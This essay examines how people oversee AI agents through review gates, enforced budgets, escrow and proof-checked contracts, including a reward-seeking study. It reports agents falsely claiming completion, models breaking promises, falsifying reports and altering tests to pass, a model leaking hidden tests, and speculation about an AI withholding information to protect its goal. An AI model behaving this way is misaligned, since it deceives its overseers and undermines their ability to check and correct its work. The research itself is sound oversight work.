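None of these studies varied the distance between gates to see which spacing worked best, but a simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an AI agent takes a wrong turn once every *m* minutes on average, and everything it does after that is wasted until a gate catches the mistake. Each gate costs the developer *r* minutes to get back into the task, on top of the time needed to read the new work. If every wasted minute takes the developer a minute to put right, and each gate catches every mistake, the best interval is roughly

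T = √(2*rm*).

With *r* = 10 and a wrong turn every four hours (*m* = 240), the gates should be about 70 minutes apart. The interval grows slowly as the AI agent gets more reliable. If the agent goes four times as long between wrong turns, the gates should be twice as far apart.

If each gate catches only half of the mistakes, the best interval falls to 40 minutes. Shortening the interval from 70 minutes to 40 reduces the time lost to gates and wasted work from about 35 minutes per hour of AI work to 30. Catching every mistake would reduce it to about 17. If the extra gates tire the developer enough to lower the catch rate from 50% to 40%, the loss rises back to 35 minutes, which cancels the gain from the shorter interval.

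So the quality of each review matters more than the exact spacing between reviews, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is a reason not to add gates that people will stop reading. In the invoicing example, 60 permission prompts at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. If only three of those prompts are for actions that could do lasting damage, the developer could review only those three and spend almost seven minutes on each. Nobody has tested whether this would raise the catch rate, but it would give the developer time to find out what a command will delete.

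The formula applies only to mistakes that someone can undo. A gate has to come before the agent deletes backups, sends data outside the company or changes a live system, however recently the developer last checked. Many developers seem to want gates like these, triggered by events in the work rather than by the time since the last check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the AI agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

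Anthropic argues from its usage data that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making the work safer. The company benefits from fewer interruptions, but the evidence on approvals supports its argument. That evidence doesn't support removing the gates before irreversible actions, or show that monitoring can replace them. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that people need to set limits beforehand, monitor the work and audit it afterwards, and that each has its own weaknesses.

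For long tasks, OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends giving Codex one lasting objective with a stopping condition it can verify. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex uses the text of the goal both as its starting instruction and as the test of whether the work is complete. Codex can therefore work for a long time without a person, but if the developer describes the goal badly, Codex will do the wrong work and count it as finished. An AI agent's own report that it has finished is a weak substitute for a gate. In the survey, 41% of developers said AI agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

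The number of tasks that one person supervises also limits how close together the gates can be. Suppose a developer runs five jobs at once, each with a gate every 70 minutes, and at each gate needs 10 minutes to get back into the task and 5 to read the new work. Reviewing all five jobs would then take 75 minutes out of every 70, so the developer has to run fewer jobs, let some of them wait, or approve work without reading it.

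## Contracts for AI agents that software enforces: budgets, deadlines and escrow

A developer supervising five AI agents can't check everything, but software can enforce some limits automatically, such as how much an agent may spend. In late 2025, two of the four agents in a research system without such limits got stuck asking each other for clarification and ran for eleven days. Their operators found out when they received a $47,000 bill.

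*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites this case as a reason to give every AI agent a contract that software enforces while the agent works.

### Seven parts and four endings

The contract has seven parts. The examples in the table are for an AI agent that reviews a proposed change to a program. The agent's budget is partly in tokens, the word fragments that providers use to measure and bill for the use of a model.

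| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the AI agent receives | The code and the number of the proposed change |
| Output | The form and minimum quality of the result | A summary, a list of problems and a verdict, with 80% of the problems found |
| Skills | The tools it may use | Reading code and running tests, but not making payments |
| Resources | How much it may consume | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, $5 |
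| Time | The start and the longest duration | 30 minutes from activation |
| Success criteria | The conditions for fulfilment | All files read, all tests run |
| Termination conditions | Events that end the contract regardless of success | A spent budget, a cancellation, a fatal error |

Each success criterion has a weight, and the AI agent fulfils the contract once the weights of the criteria it has met add up to at least a set threshold. If three criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8, the agent can skip the third. In this example, any criterion that is essential to the principal needs a weight above 0.2.

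A contract starts as a draft and becomes active once the resources are available and someone activates it. It ends as fulfilled if the AI agent meets the success criteria within the limits, violated if the agent uses up a resource first, expired if time runs out, or terminated if someone cancels it.

This life cycle has no gates, and Ye and Tan leave milestones and human approval to future work. A principal who wants gates can still write a separate contract for each phase.

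### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An AI agent may split its task among other AI agents, called sub-agents, and give each one its own contract. Under Ye and Tan's conservation rule, the sub-agents' budgets may not add up to more than the parent's. If sub-agent j receives b_j of a resource and the parent has B, then

Σ b_j ≤ B

must hold for every resource separately.

Suppose an AI agent has 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 to produce a market report. It keeps 10% in reserve (Ye and Tan suggest 10–15%) and divides the rest among three sub-agents.

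| | Tokens | Calls | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 45,000 | 30 | $2.50 |
| Analyst | 25,000 | 5 | $1.00 |
| Writer | 20,000 | 10 | $1.00 |
| Reserve | 10,000 | 5 | $0.50 |
| Parent's total | 100,000 | 50 | $5.00 |

The researcher can hire helpers, but only within its share. If it gives one helper 20 calls and tries to give another 15, the software refuses the second contract, even if plenty of tokens and money are left. If the researcher finishes with 15,000 tokens unused, they return to the reserve, which then holds 25,000.

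Even when the budgets add up correctly, the sub-agents can still overspend, because the software counts a model call's tokens only after the call has ended. Suppose the researcher uses all 45,000 of its tokens. The analyst has used 24,000 of its 25,000 when it makes a call that takes another 12,000, so the software stops it at 36,000. If the writer then uses its full 20,000, the total is 101,000.

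A stricter program reserves the most a call could cost before the call starts, and blocks the call if the budget can't cover that amount. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) built such a program, which would have blocked the analyst's last call. By default it reserves four to six times what calls actually cost, so it can also block a call that the remaining budget would have covered. It can't reliably cap spending on models that reason at length before answering, because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that a call's output limit doesn't include.

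Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overspending between 2023 and 2026. In a direct comparison, Agent Contracts, Khan's program, and a simple Python counter kept to a spending cap equally well, so a cap can work without the formal framework. Careful bookkeeping matters more when several sub-agents draw on one budget at once. An ordinary counter overspent in all 30 trials of that situation, while a counter that let only one sub-agent draw at a time never did.

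Refunds can also cause overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two sub-agents that are each allowed one payment. The second sub-agent makes its payment. The first sends its payment, but the reply gets lost, so the software assumes the payment failed and refunds the first sub-agent's share of the budget. The second sub-agent spends the refund. The first sub-agent's payment then goes through after all, so the two have made three payments on a budget for two.

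Zhu and Wang propose keeping the amount reserved until the receiving service confirms whether the payment happened. This keeps spending within the limit, but the money stays unavailable for as long as nobody can confirm the outcome.

### Fewer tokens, and perhaps fewer solutions

Ye and Tan tested their contracts in four experiments, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models.

| Task | Comparison | Main result |
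|---|---|---|
| 70 coding problems | A 50,000-token budget and three rounds of revision, against no token limit and six rounds | 90% fewer tokens; 52.9% solved instead of 60.0% |
| 50 research topics | Budgets and search limits for three sub-agents, against none | No allocation above the total; less variable quality |
| 50 logic puzzles | Three contracts with different limits on time and reasoning | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
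| 24 crisis messages | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds, against neither | 23% fewer tokens; no significant difference in quality |

In the coding experiment, one AI agent wrote a program and another tested it, then approved it or sent it back. The contract cut average use from 34,606 to 3,461 tokens per problem. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, about twice the average, so a few very long attempts probably account for much of the reduction.

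The token budget itself didn't stop any of the attempts. With a contract, the standard deviation of token use was only about 3,200, too small for any of the 70 attempts to have reached 50,000. The saving must have come from the limit of three rounds and from the messages that told the AI agents how much of their budget they had used. The experiment changed both at once, so we can't tell which mattered more.

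Of 70 problems, AI agents with a contract solved 37 and those without one solved 42. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss. If the loss is real, the contract saved about 436,000 tokens for each solution lost, or 87 cents at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens. In that case, the contract isn't worth using for anyone who values a working program at more than 87 cents.

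The research experiment divided 100,000 tokens among a researcher, an analyst and a reporter. As expected, the software never allocated more than the total, because it checks this before the work starts. In one trial, however, an AI agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it, which is the weakness described above.

AI judges also rated the quality of the research reports. The variance of their scores was almost 27 times higher without contracts, mostly because of one very bad report. Excluding that report, it was 1.4 times higher.

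In the puzzle experiment, AI agents that were allowed more reasoning solved more puzzles, but the deadline may explain most of the difference between the strictest contract and the most generous one. The strictest contract also had the shortest deadline, 30 seconds instead of 90, and 26% of its attempts timed out, compared with 10% under the most generous. If timeouts were counted as failures, the agents solved 35 of the 37 puzzles they finished under the strictest contract and 43 of the 45 they finished under the most generous.

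In the crisis experiment, one AI agent without a contract got stuck in an evaluation loop and never submitted a message. The same task succeeded with a contract, so limits can sometimes prevent failure as well as save money.

### Actions that need a proof

Stopping an AI agent after it breaks a limit is too late if nobody can undo the action. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the agent to prove that an action respects the contract before the action runs. The agent works inside an "Airlock", an isolated environment whose software carries out an action only after checking that its proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one can be hard, so a small program can control a much more capable agent.

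In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the designated consulate. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee in escrow, meaning a third party keeps the money until the work is done.

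Before each action, the AI agent must prove that the clauses will hold whatever the action leads to. If s is the current state, i is the requested action, D(i, s, s′) means that the action can lead to state s′, and C(s′) means that all the clauses hold there, the main thing to prove is

for every s′: D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′).

Suppose the AI agent has committed €900 of the family's €2,000 budget and wants to book a room that costs up to €700 with fees. The total would be between €900 and €1,600, so the budget clause holds in every case. For a room that costs up to €1,200, the total could reach €2,100, so there is no valid proof that the clause holds. The family doesn't have to set a limit for each night, because the agent can divide the €2,000 as it likes.

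The agency's AI agent doesn't act entirely in the family's interest. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The AI agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books a night for €900.

Later, an email claiming to be from the visa office asks for the passport to be sent to an unknown address. The AI agent is deceived, but the Airlock blocks the transfer because the recipient isn't the consulate, so it doesn't need to detect the fraud.

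The AI agent also tries to collect the fee while the visa is still pending, but can't prove that the job is complete. Once it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, it can prove this, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

Neither side can use this payment to hold up the other, much as if a court could verify the delivery immediately. But the refund covers only the escrow. If the consulate refuses the visa after the AI agent has booked the hotels, the family may still owe up to €2,000 for them, and the agency gets nothing for its work. An extra clause could require the visa before any booking that the family can't cancel, so that the cheap and uncertain step comes first.

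### What the guarantee depends on

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold whatever the AI agent's goals are, even if it is malicious, but the proof depends on the rest of the system.

The proof checker and the Airlock must work as specified, and the AI agent must have no way to act except through the Airlock. The Airlock's control program must start the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses and keep it in such a state between actions. Each tool's description must cover everything the tool might do.

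The records must also be accurate. If a hotel charges a fee that the booking system didn't report, the family can pay €2,100 while the record shows €1,900. The clauses must express what the family wants. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, would pay for a useless trip.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the AI agent will get anything done. If the agent can't find a proof in time, it can't act, even when the action would have been harmless. The deadline ensures that the Airlock starts a refund if the job isn't complete, but a failure at the bank could still delay the payment.

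Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They haven't yet measured how often AI agents find the proofs they need, or how the arrangement's overhead compares with that of simpler safeguards.

### Paying for a second check only when it helps

It is hard to prove that an AI provider used the model the customer paid for. The provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper one, which is a form of moral hazard. Paying only for good results discourages this, but someone has to check the results, and a thorough check can cost more than it saves.

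*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that start with a cheap check and add an expensive one only after certain results. Each contract sets in advance which results lead to the second check and what the provider earns in each case.

Suppose a good model costs the provider 20 cents per task and a poor one costs almost nothing. A free, quick check passes 80% of the good model's answers and 50% of the poor one's. The good model is worthwhile for the provider only if the bonus for passing is at least 20/(0.8 − 0.5), or about 67 cents. At that bonus, the customer pays an average of 53 cents per task.

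The customer could also add a thorough check that costs 20 cents and passes 80% of the good model's answers and 20% of the poor one's. If the two checks' errors are independent, the good model passes both 64% of the time and the poor one 10%. A bonus of 37 cents is then enough. Including the bonus, the customer pays 44 cents per task to run both checks every time, or 40 cents to run the thorough check only on answers that passed the quick one.

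Saig and colleagues calculated the best contract for a benchmark of 805 questions, where the provider could choose among three OpenAI models. The quick check was whether an answer had more than 250 characters. In the thorough check, a human compared the answer with another model's. They assumed an answer that won this comparison was worth $2 to the customer.

The best contract inspected only the short answers, paying 47 cents for those that won and 3 cents for each long answer. These terms were enough to make the provider choose the most expensive model. The customer gained $1.00 per question after costs, 14% more than under the best contract without adaptive checks.

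A real provider could pad a weak answer to more than 250 characters, avoid the inspection and collect the 3 cents. The model leaves out this simple kind of window dressing because the provider chooses only which AI model to use.

A second experiment used data on 500 software bugs, with two tests as the quick check and eight as the thorough one. When tests were cheap, the best contract required the extra tests after both of the first two passed. At a higher price it required them only after both failed, and at a still higher price it never required them. This makes sense if the good model seldom fails, because testing further only after failures then costs much less. For example, if the model passes 65% of tests, both of the first two pass 42% of the time and both fail only 12% of the time.

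### Whether anyone uses escrow for AI agents

By October 2026, AI agents were buying more than ever, according to *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), and Mastercard was offering a product called Pay for Machines. But a payment system doesn't necessarily hold the money until the work is done. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 systems and standards. Three of them, AP2, x402 and MPP, authorise payments without establishing whether the work meets the agreement.

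*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed standard for escrow on the Ethereum blockchain. A client pays the agreed sum into a program that holds it. The provider submits the work, and an evaluator chosen at the start approves or rejects it. The program pays the provider if the work is approved and refunds the client if it is rejected. If the deadline passes before the evaluator decides, anyone can trigger a refund.

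The refund rule protects the client better than the provider, because it applies even after the provider has submitted the work. The client may also be the evaluator, and could then receive good work, do nothing until the deadline and get the money back. An independent evaluator reduces this danger, but the provider still loses the payment if the evaluator misses the deadline.

*ERC-8183* also covers only a single job with a single payment. In the online discussion of the proposal, one participant asked for two linked jobs, for tasks such as opening an investment and closing it later. Without linked jobs, a client can pay for several phases by creating a new job for each, but nothing commits the client to the next one.

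*ERC-8183* was still a draft standard in November 2026. Earlier that year, the developers of one evaluator service wrote in the discussion of the standard that the service was on a test network and that they were preparing for an outside audit.

Virtuals, a platform where AI agents trade with each other, has an escrow system. Yet *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites an unaudited figure of more than $3 million for transactions made there without escrow or verification.

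The number of registered AI agents isn't good evidence of real use either. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied a registry on three blockchains that listed more than 170,000 AI agents by May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid entry with at least one service that a client could contact. Between 59% and 91% of the reviewers appeared to be coordinated fakes, so a client can't rely on the ratings to choose a provider.

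Escrow for AI agents exists, but these sources give no reliable figure for how much work it pays for. New designs are still appearing. For example, *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes refundable purchases for goods and services that are delivered later.

### Work whose quality is a matter of judgement

Sun and colleagues distinguish objective tasks, whose results a program can check, from subjective ones, which need judgement. For the market report in the earlier example, a program can check the spending, the deadline and the length, but not whether the analysis is sound.

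A numerical target in a contract may also depend on a hidden judgement. In Ye and Tan's example, a code reviewer must find 80% of the problems in a proposed change, but nobody can measure that percentage without already knowing all the problems.

The hotel ratings in the travel contract are a similar case. The family and the agency agree on an AI model and a prompt, and accept the resulting ratings as correct. The proof shows that the model gave a hotel at least a 7, but the family may still hate it. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to get a better rating, and suggest testing the rating procedure on borderline and misleading examples before signing.

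Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers wrongly approves 10% of bad work and their mistakes are independent, a majority wrongly approves only 2.8%. If all three rely on the same model and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. Sun and colleagues warn about shared errors because an escrow program pays out on a mistaken approval just as it does on a correct one.

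For subjective work, software can limit an AI agent's spending and time, but the principal still needs a reviewer who can tell whether the result is good. If that reviewer is a person, the escrow's reliability depends on how carefully that person reviews the work, and developers were often inattentive when they approved individual actions.

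## Whether limited phases keep an AI agent's work bounded

A budget or an escrow account limits a single job. The case for staging an AI agent's work rests on the broader claim that a long, uncertain project stays under control if the principal divides it into small enough jobs. Each phase gives the agent a fixed sum of money, a deadline and access to certain tools and files. When the phase ends, all three expire, and nothing more happens until someone decides to start another.

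### Bounded tasks as an answer to an older worry

Drexler (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was replying to a worry about very capable AI, which researchers call instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out that many different goals give a system reasons to seek the same things along the way, such as more resources or its own survival.

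Drexler replied that the argument that AI systems will seek resources and self-preservation applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A program that has to translate one sentence gains nothing by acquiring more computers or by continuing to run after it finishes. Drexler thought most useful AI work was similarly limited and could be done by services that deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Even research on curing cancer can be divided into separate tasks, such as modelling cells, running experiments and allocating the budget, and the law already requires people to oversee some of them.

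Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes something closer to a staged contract. Several AI systems propose competing plans, people choose among them with advice from other AI systems, and specialised systems carry out tasks with set budgets and authority. The results feed into the next version of the plan. Drexler calls this arrangement an open agency.

This shows how people could organise the work, but not that a system with a limited task will keep to limited means. The 2019 report also contains a counterexample from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A system with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery. A budget prevents this only if the system can't get around it.

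### Small phases can add up

Even a budget that works perfectly for each phase may not limit the project. Suppose a project is bound to fail, each phase costs 100, and each gate stops the project with probability q. The principal always pays for the first phase, pays for the second with probability 1 − q, for the third with probability (1 − q)², and so on. Expected spending is

100 × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = 100/q.

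If each phase uses its full budget of 100 and each gate has a one-half chance of stopping the project, the expected total is 200. If the chance is one tenth, the expected total is 1,000, even though no phase exceeds its budget.

The principal can solve this with an overall limit, which software can enforce as easily as a limit on one phase. The table shows the effect of a limit of 500, or five phases.

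| Chance that a gate stops the project | Expected spending without a limit | Chance of spending more than 500 without a limit | Expected spending with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 200 | 3% | 194 |
| 1/4 | 400 | 24% | 305 |
| 1/10 | 1,000 | 59% | 410 |

The limit matters most when the gates are weak, but it also ends a sound project that needs a sixth phase. The principal also has to keep to it. If the principal adds another 500 half the time when a failing project reaches the limit, expected spending in the last row rises from 410 to about 580.

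Without a limit, the formula can also understate the risk when the same person reviews every phase. Suppose half of all reviewers stop a failing project with probability 1/2 at each gate, and the other half with probability 1/10. Putting the average probability, 30%, into the formula gives expected spending of 333. But the lenient reviewers' projects run much longer, so the true average is (200 + 1,000)/2 = 600.

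Access can also add up across phases. Suppose the first phase gives an AI agent access to a customer database to count orders, and the second gives it an email account to send a report. Each permission is fairly safe by itself, but if the agent still has access to the database in the second phase, it can email the customer list to a stranger. Permissions should expire at each gate, and the principal should decide at the start which ones the agent must never hold together.

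### Harm within one phase

An overall limit doesn't help when a single action causes the damage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind researchers, separates reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it to someone outside the company, making a financial trade or deleting a database. It recommends stricter limits on authority for irreversible tasks.

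Suppose a phase has a budget of $5 and a 0.1% chance of a mistake that costs $50,000. The expected loss is $50, ten times the budget. A smaller budget wouldn't reduce that loss, but a review just before the dangerous action might. If the reviewer catches 80% of these mistakes, the review saves $40 on average. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the share of testers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, it saves $6.80 and may not be worth the reviewer's time.

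The principal also has to know which actions need a gate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why no list of such actions will be complete. They liken the goal a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract, since neither can cover every situation. In an example they take from earlier work on AI safety, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the designer rewarded it only for moving boxes.

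It is safer to list the actions an AI agent may take without asking, and require approval for everything else, than to list the forbidden ones. An unforeseen action then leads to an unnecessary question instead of damage. The principal can also make some actions reversible, for instance by holding outgoing emails for an hour or having the agent work on a copy of the database. This helps even when nobody recognises the danger in advance, as long as someone notices the mistake in time.

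An AI agent may also start things that continue after the phase is over, such as a program scheduled to run every night or a subscription to a paid service. These commitments don't end when the budget is spent, so the principal needs to check what is still running before closing a phase.

### Passing the gate instead of doing the work

Founders sometimes make their companies look better than they are before a financing round because they fear losing their money and their jobs. An AI agent may do something similar because its training rewarded it for passing tests.

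Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The trained model may do what its developers intended, or it may do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, so a principal can't tell which kind it has just by watching the model pass.

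To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on many invented articles, memos and other documents set in a world where the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. They didn't put this information in the prompt because a model might recognise it as a test.

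Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training, and a second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

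The researchers also tested harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed much less when neither of the competing preferences was the grader's, which suggests that the models hadn't just become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

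Drexler argued that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that guides training, not something the trained system must value. That distinction still holds, but Højmark and colleagues show that training can produce a system that seeks the grader's approval anyway.

The evidence comes from only one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was smaller or uncertain in two of the four main coding tests. Safety training might have reduced the effect, so the 87% figure doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Training a model on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief.

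Højmark and colleagues got a similar result with models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by changing the tests. In one comparison, beliefs about the grader's taste shifted the behaviour of the original gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points, and that of its cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

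The 9% figure is partly good news for gates, because the late version broke its promise less often than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. If a principal can see everything that matters and reward it, an AI agent that seeks approval may do very good work. The danger is in what the reviewer can't see. A principal who gets an honest report at a gate that rewards honesty learns little about what the AI agent will do where it expects no check or a different one.

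More gates can even help an AI agent pass the last one. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model's intermediate submissions contained code that exploited weaknesses and exposed information about the task's hidden tests. In a staged project, the principal can reduce this risk by running the final tests on a separate computer and revealing none of their details at earlier gates.

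Economists have studied a related problem with human workers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the argument for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores, because a bonus would draw effort away from teaching skills that are harder to measure. For an AI agent, this argument applies mainly to the developer who chooses what to reward in training. A principal who hires a finished agent can't undo that training, but can change the tests from one gate to the next and include some that are hard to anticipate.

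### Aims that outlast a phase

A time limit doesn't limit how much an AI agent tries to achieve. Drexler describes a system with internet access and the goal of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet on a fall in share prices and then cause one by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. If a principal told it to earn as much as possible by Friday, the deadline would be short but the goal would still be open-ended. A safer instruction sets a sufficient target, such as finding $10,000 in savings among last year's invoices, and tells the agent to stop when it gets there.

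Even a well-written task may not govern everything the AI agent does. One of Drexler's safeguards was to use fixed systems without memory, so that a system started fresh on each problem and couldn't build up a plan across several. Many AI agents no longer work that way. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes personal AI agents that keep their own mailbox, long-term memory and a continuing stream of tasks. Such an agent can write itself a note in the first phase and act on it in the fourth.

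The principal could start each phase with a new copy of the AI agent that has an empty memory, but staging is valuable because later phases use what earlier ones revealed. An agent with no record of why the first design failed may propose it again. As a compromise, the principal could carry over only a written record that they have read and approved. The record has to be short enough to read properly, so it will leave out some useful knowledge.

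Clearing an agent's memory also doesn't change the trained model. If training has produced a tendency to seek the grader's approval, every new copy starts with that tendency. Unlike a new human manager, a fresh copy of the agent doesn't bring different habits and loyalties to a gate. A principal who wants an independent view should use a different model or a person.

People often leave a contract incomplete on purpose and plan to renegotiate it when they know more, much as a principal does by staging a project. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility that a future advanced AI system might withhold information to keep its goal if it predicted that its designers would change it. The system would then have a reason to influence the review at which the principal meant to correct it. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues don't test this, since they measure how a model responds to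 a grader and not whether it protects a goal from one phase to the next.

### What an AI agent has to lose

In the vase example, a human worker on the same contract as the robot would walk around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract. A worker who breaks the vase may lose the job, find it harder to get another, feel ashamed or have to pay for the damage.

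Developers train today's language models on a great deal of text about what people expect, so an AI agent may well have learned that it shouldn't break vases. But it usually has no savings to pay for one, and nobody has shown that it feels shame. The risk of dismissal, another of the worker's reasons for care, looks the easiest to recreate, because a principal can refuse to fund the next phase.

Su models when this threat would work. Suppose an AI agent gets a bonus of 10 for each success that the principal confirms, and the principal checks 80% of the time. High effort costs 4 and succeeds 80% of the time, while low effort costs 1 and succeeds 50% of the time. (Su uses these costs to describe how the software behaves, not what it feels.) On a single task, the agent's expected payoff is higher with low effort (10 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 1 = 3) than with high effort (10 × 0.8 × 0.8 − 4 = 2.4).

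Now suppose the principal will end the relationship after a confirmed failure. Let δ be the weight that the AI agent's behaviour gives to the next task compared with the present one. By Su's formula, high effort is the better choice for the agent if δ is at least (3 − 2.4)/3, or 20%. But the formula assumes that low effort always ends the relationship, whereas the principal sees only failures, not effort. With these numbers, a check reveals a failure after 16% of high-effort tasks and 40% of low-effort ones. Allowing for this raises the required δ to about 56%.

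Nobody knows what δ is for a real AI agent, or whether the concept applies to one. In Su's experiment with two models and 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Changing the resources that the software gave the AI agents raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost, but the extra computing power alone could explain the improvement. Neither result tests the threat of dismissal. Su's evidence on long relationships comes from a simulation that assumes AI agents respond to incentives.

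Making an AI agent respond to the threat of being stopped could also be a mistake. If the agent's behaviour depends on whether its project will continue, it has a reason to keep a bad project alive, as the managers of a company with only one drug do. Drexler's argument depends on the agent having no such interest in its own future. For now, the principal should treat stopping as a way to cut off money and access, which works whether or not the agent responds to the threat.

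Hold-up may be less of a problem with AI agents than with people. A founder can threaten to leave with much of the knowledge about the project, but a principal who keeps the files and work records can give them to another AI agent. The agent's supplier could still raise its prices, so this protection depends on having a second supplier whose system can take over.

### Fixed gates or calls for help

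Tomašev and colleagues draw on contingency theory, the idea in management research that the best way to organise work depends on the circumstances. They accept rigid checks in a stable setting. When uncertainty is high, they question whether a principal should schedule gates at all, and want people to step in when a problem arises instead. This seems to contradict the case for staging, which is strongest when nobody knows how a project will go.

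Their point has some force, because a principal who sets the gates before the work begins has to guess where the important decisions will fall. If the AI agent discovers ten minutes after a gate that the whole approach is wrong, waiting for the next gate wastes the rest of the phase.

Calls for help, which Tomašev and colleagues call escalation, depend on the AI agent recognising the problem and reporting it. They describe current AI systems as complying with any request, even an ambiguous one, as long as it doesn't trigger a safety filter. They want AI agents that stop and question ambiguous requests. Until AI agents do this reliably, a lack of escalations isn't good evidence that the work is going well.

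Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an advanced system's willingness to ask for human input could show how closely its aims match those of its designers. They also recognize that counting the questions wouldn't be enough, because a system could ask often about matters where the answer would change little and proceed without asking where its aims differ most from the principal's.

A principal can use gates and also rely on the AI agent to ask for help. Suppose an eight-hour job goes wrong at a random moment. With only gates, set every two hours and catching every mistake, the agent works in the wrong direction for an hour on average. Now suppose there are no gates, but the agent asks for help at once in 70% of cases and otherwise continues to the end. It then works in the wrong direction for an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 hours. With both methods, the average is 0.3 × 1 hour, or 18 minutes.

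Software can also trigger a review without waiting for the AI agent to ask, for example when spending reaches twice the plan or when the agent first tries to use a new tool. Someone has to choose these triggers beforehand, so they will miss problems nobody thought of. A scheduled gate still gives the principal a chance to notice such problems, provided the reviewer looks at the work itself as well as the agent's report.
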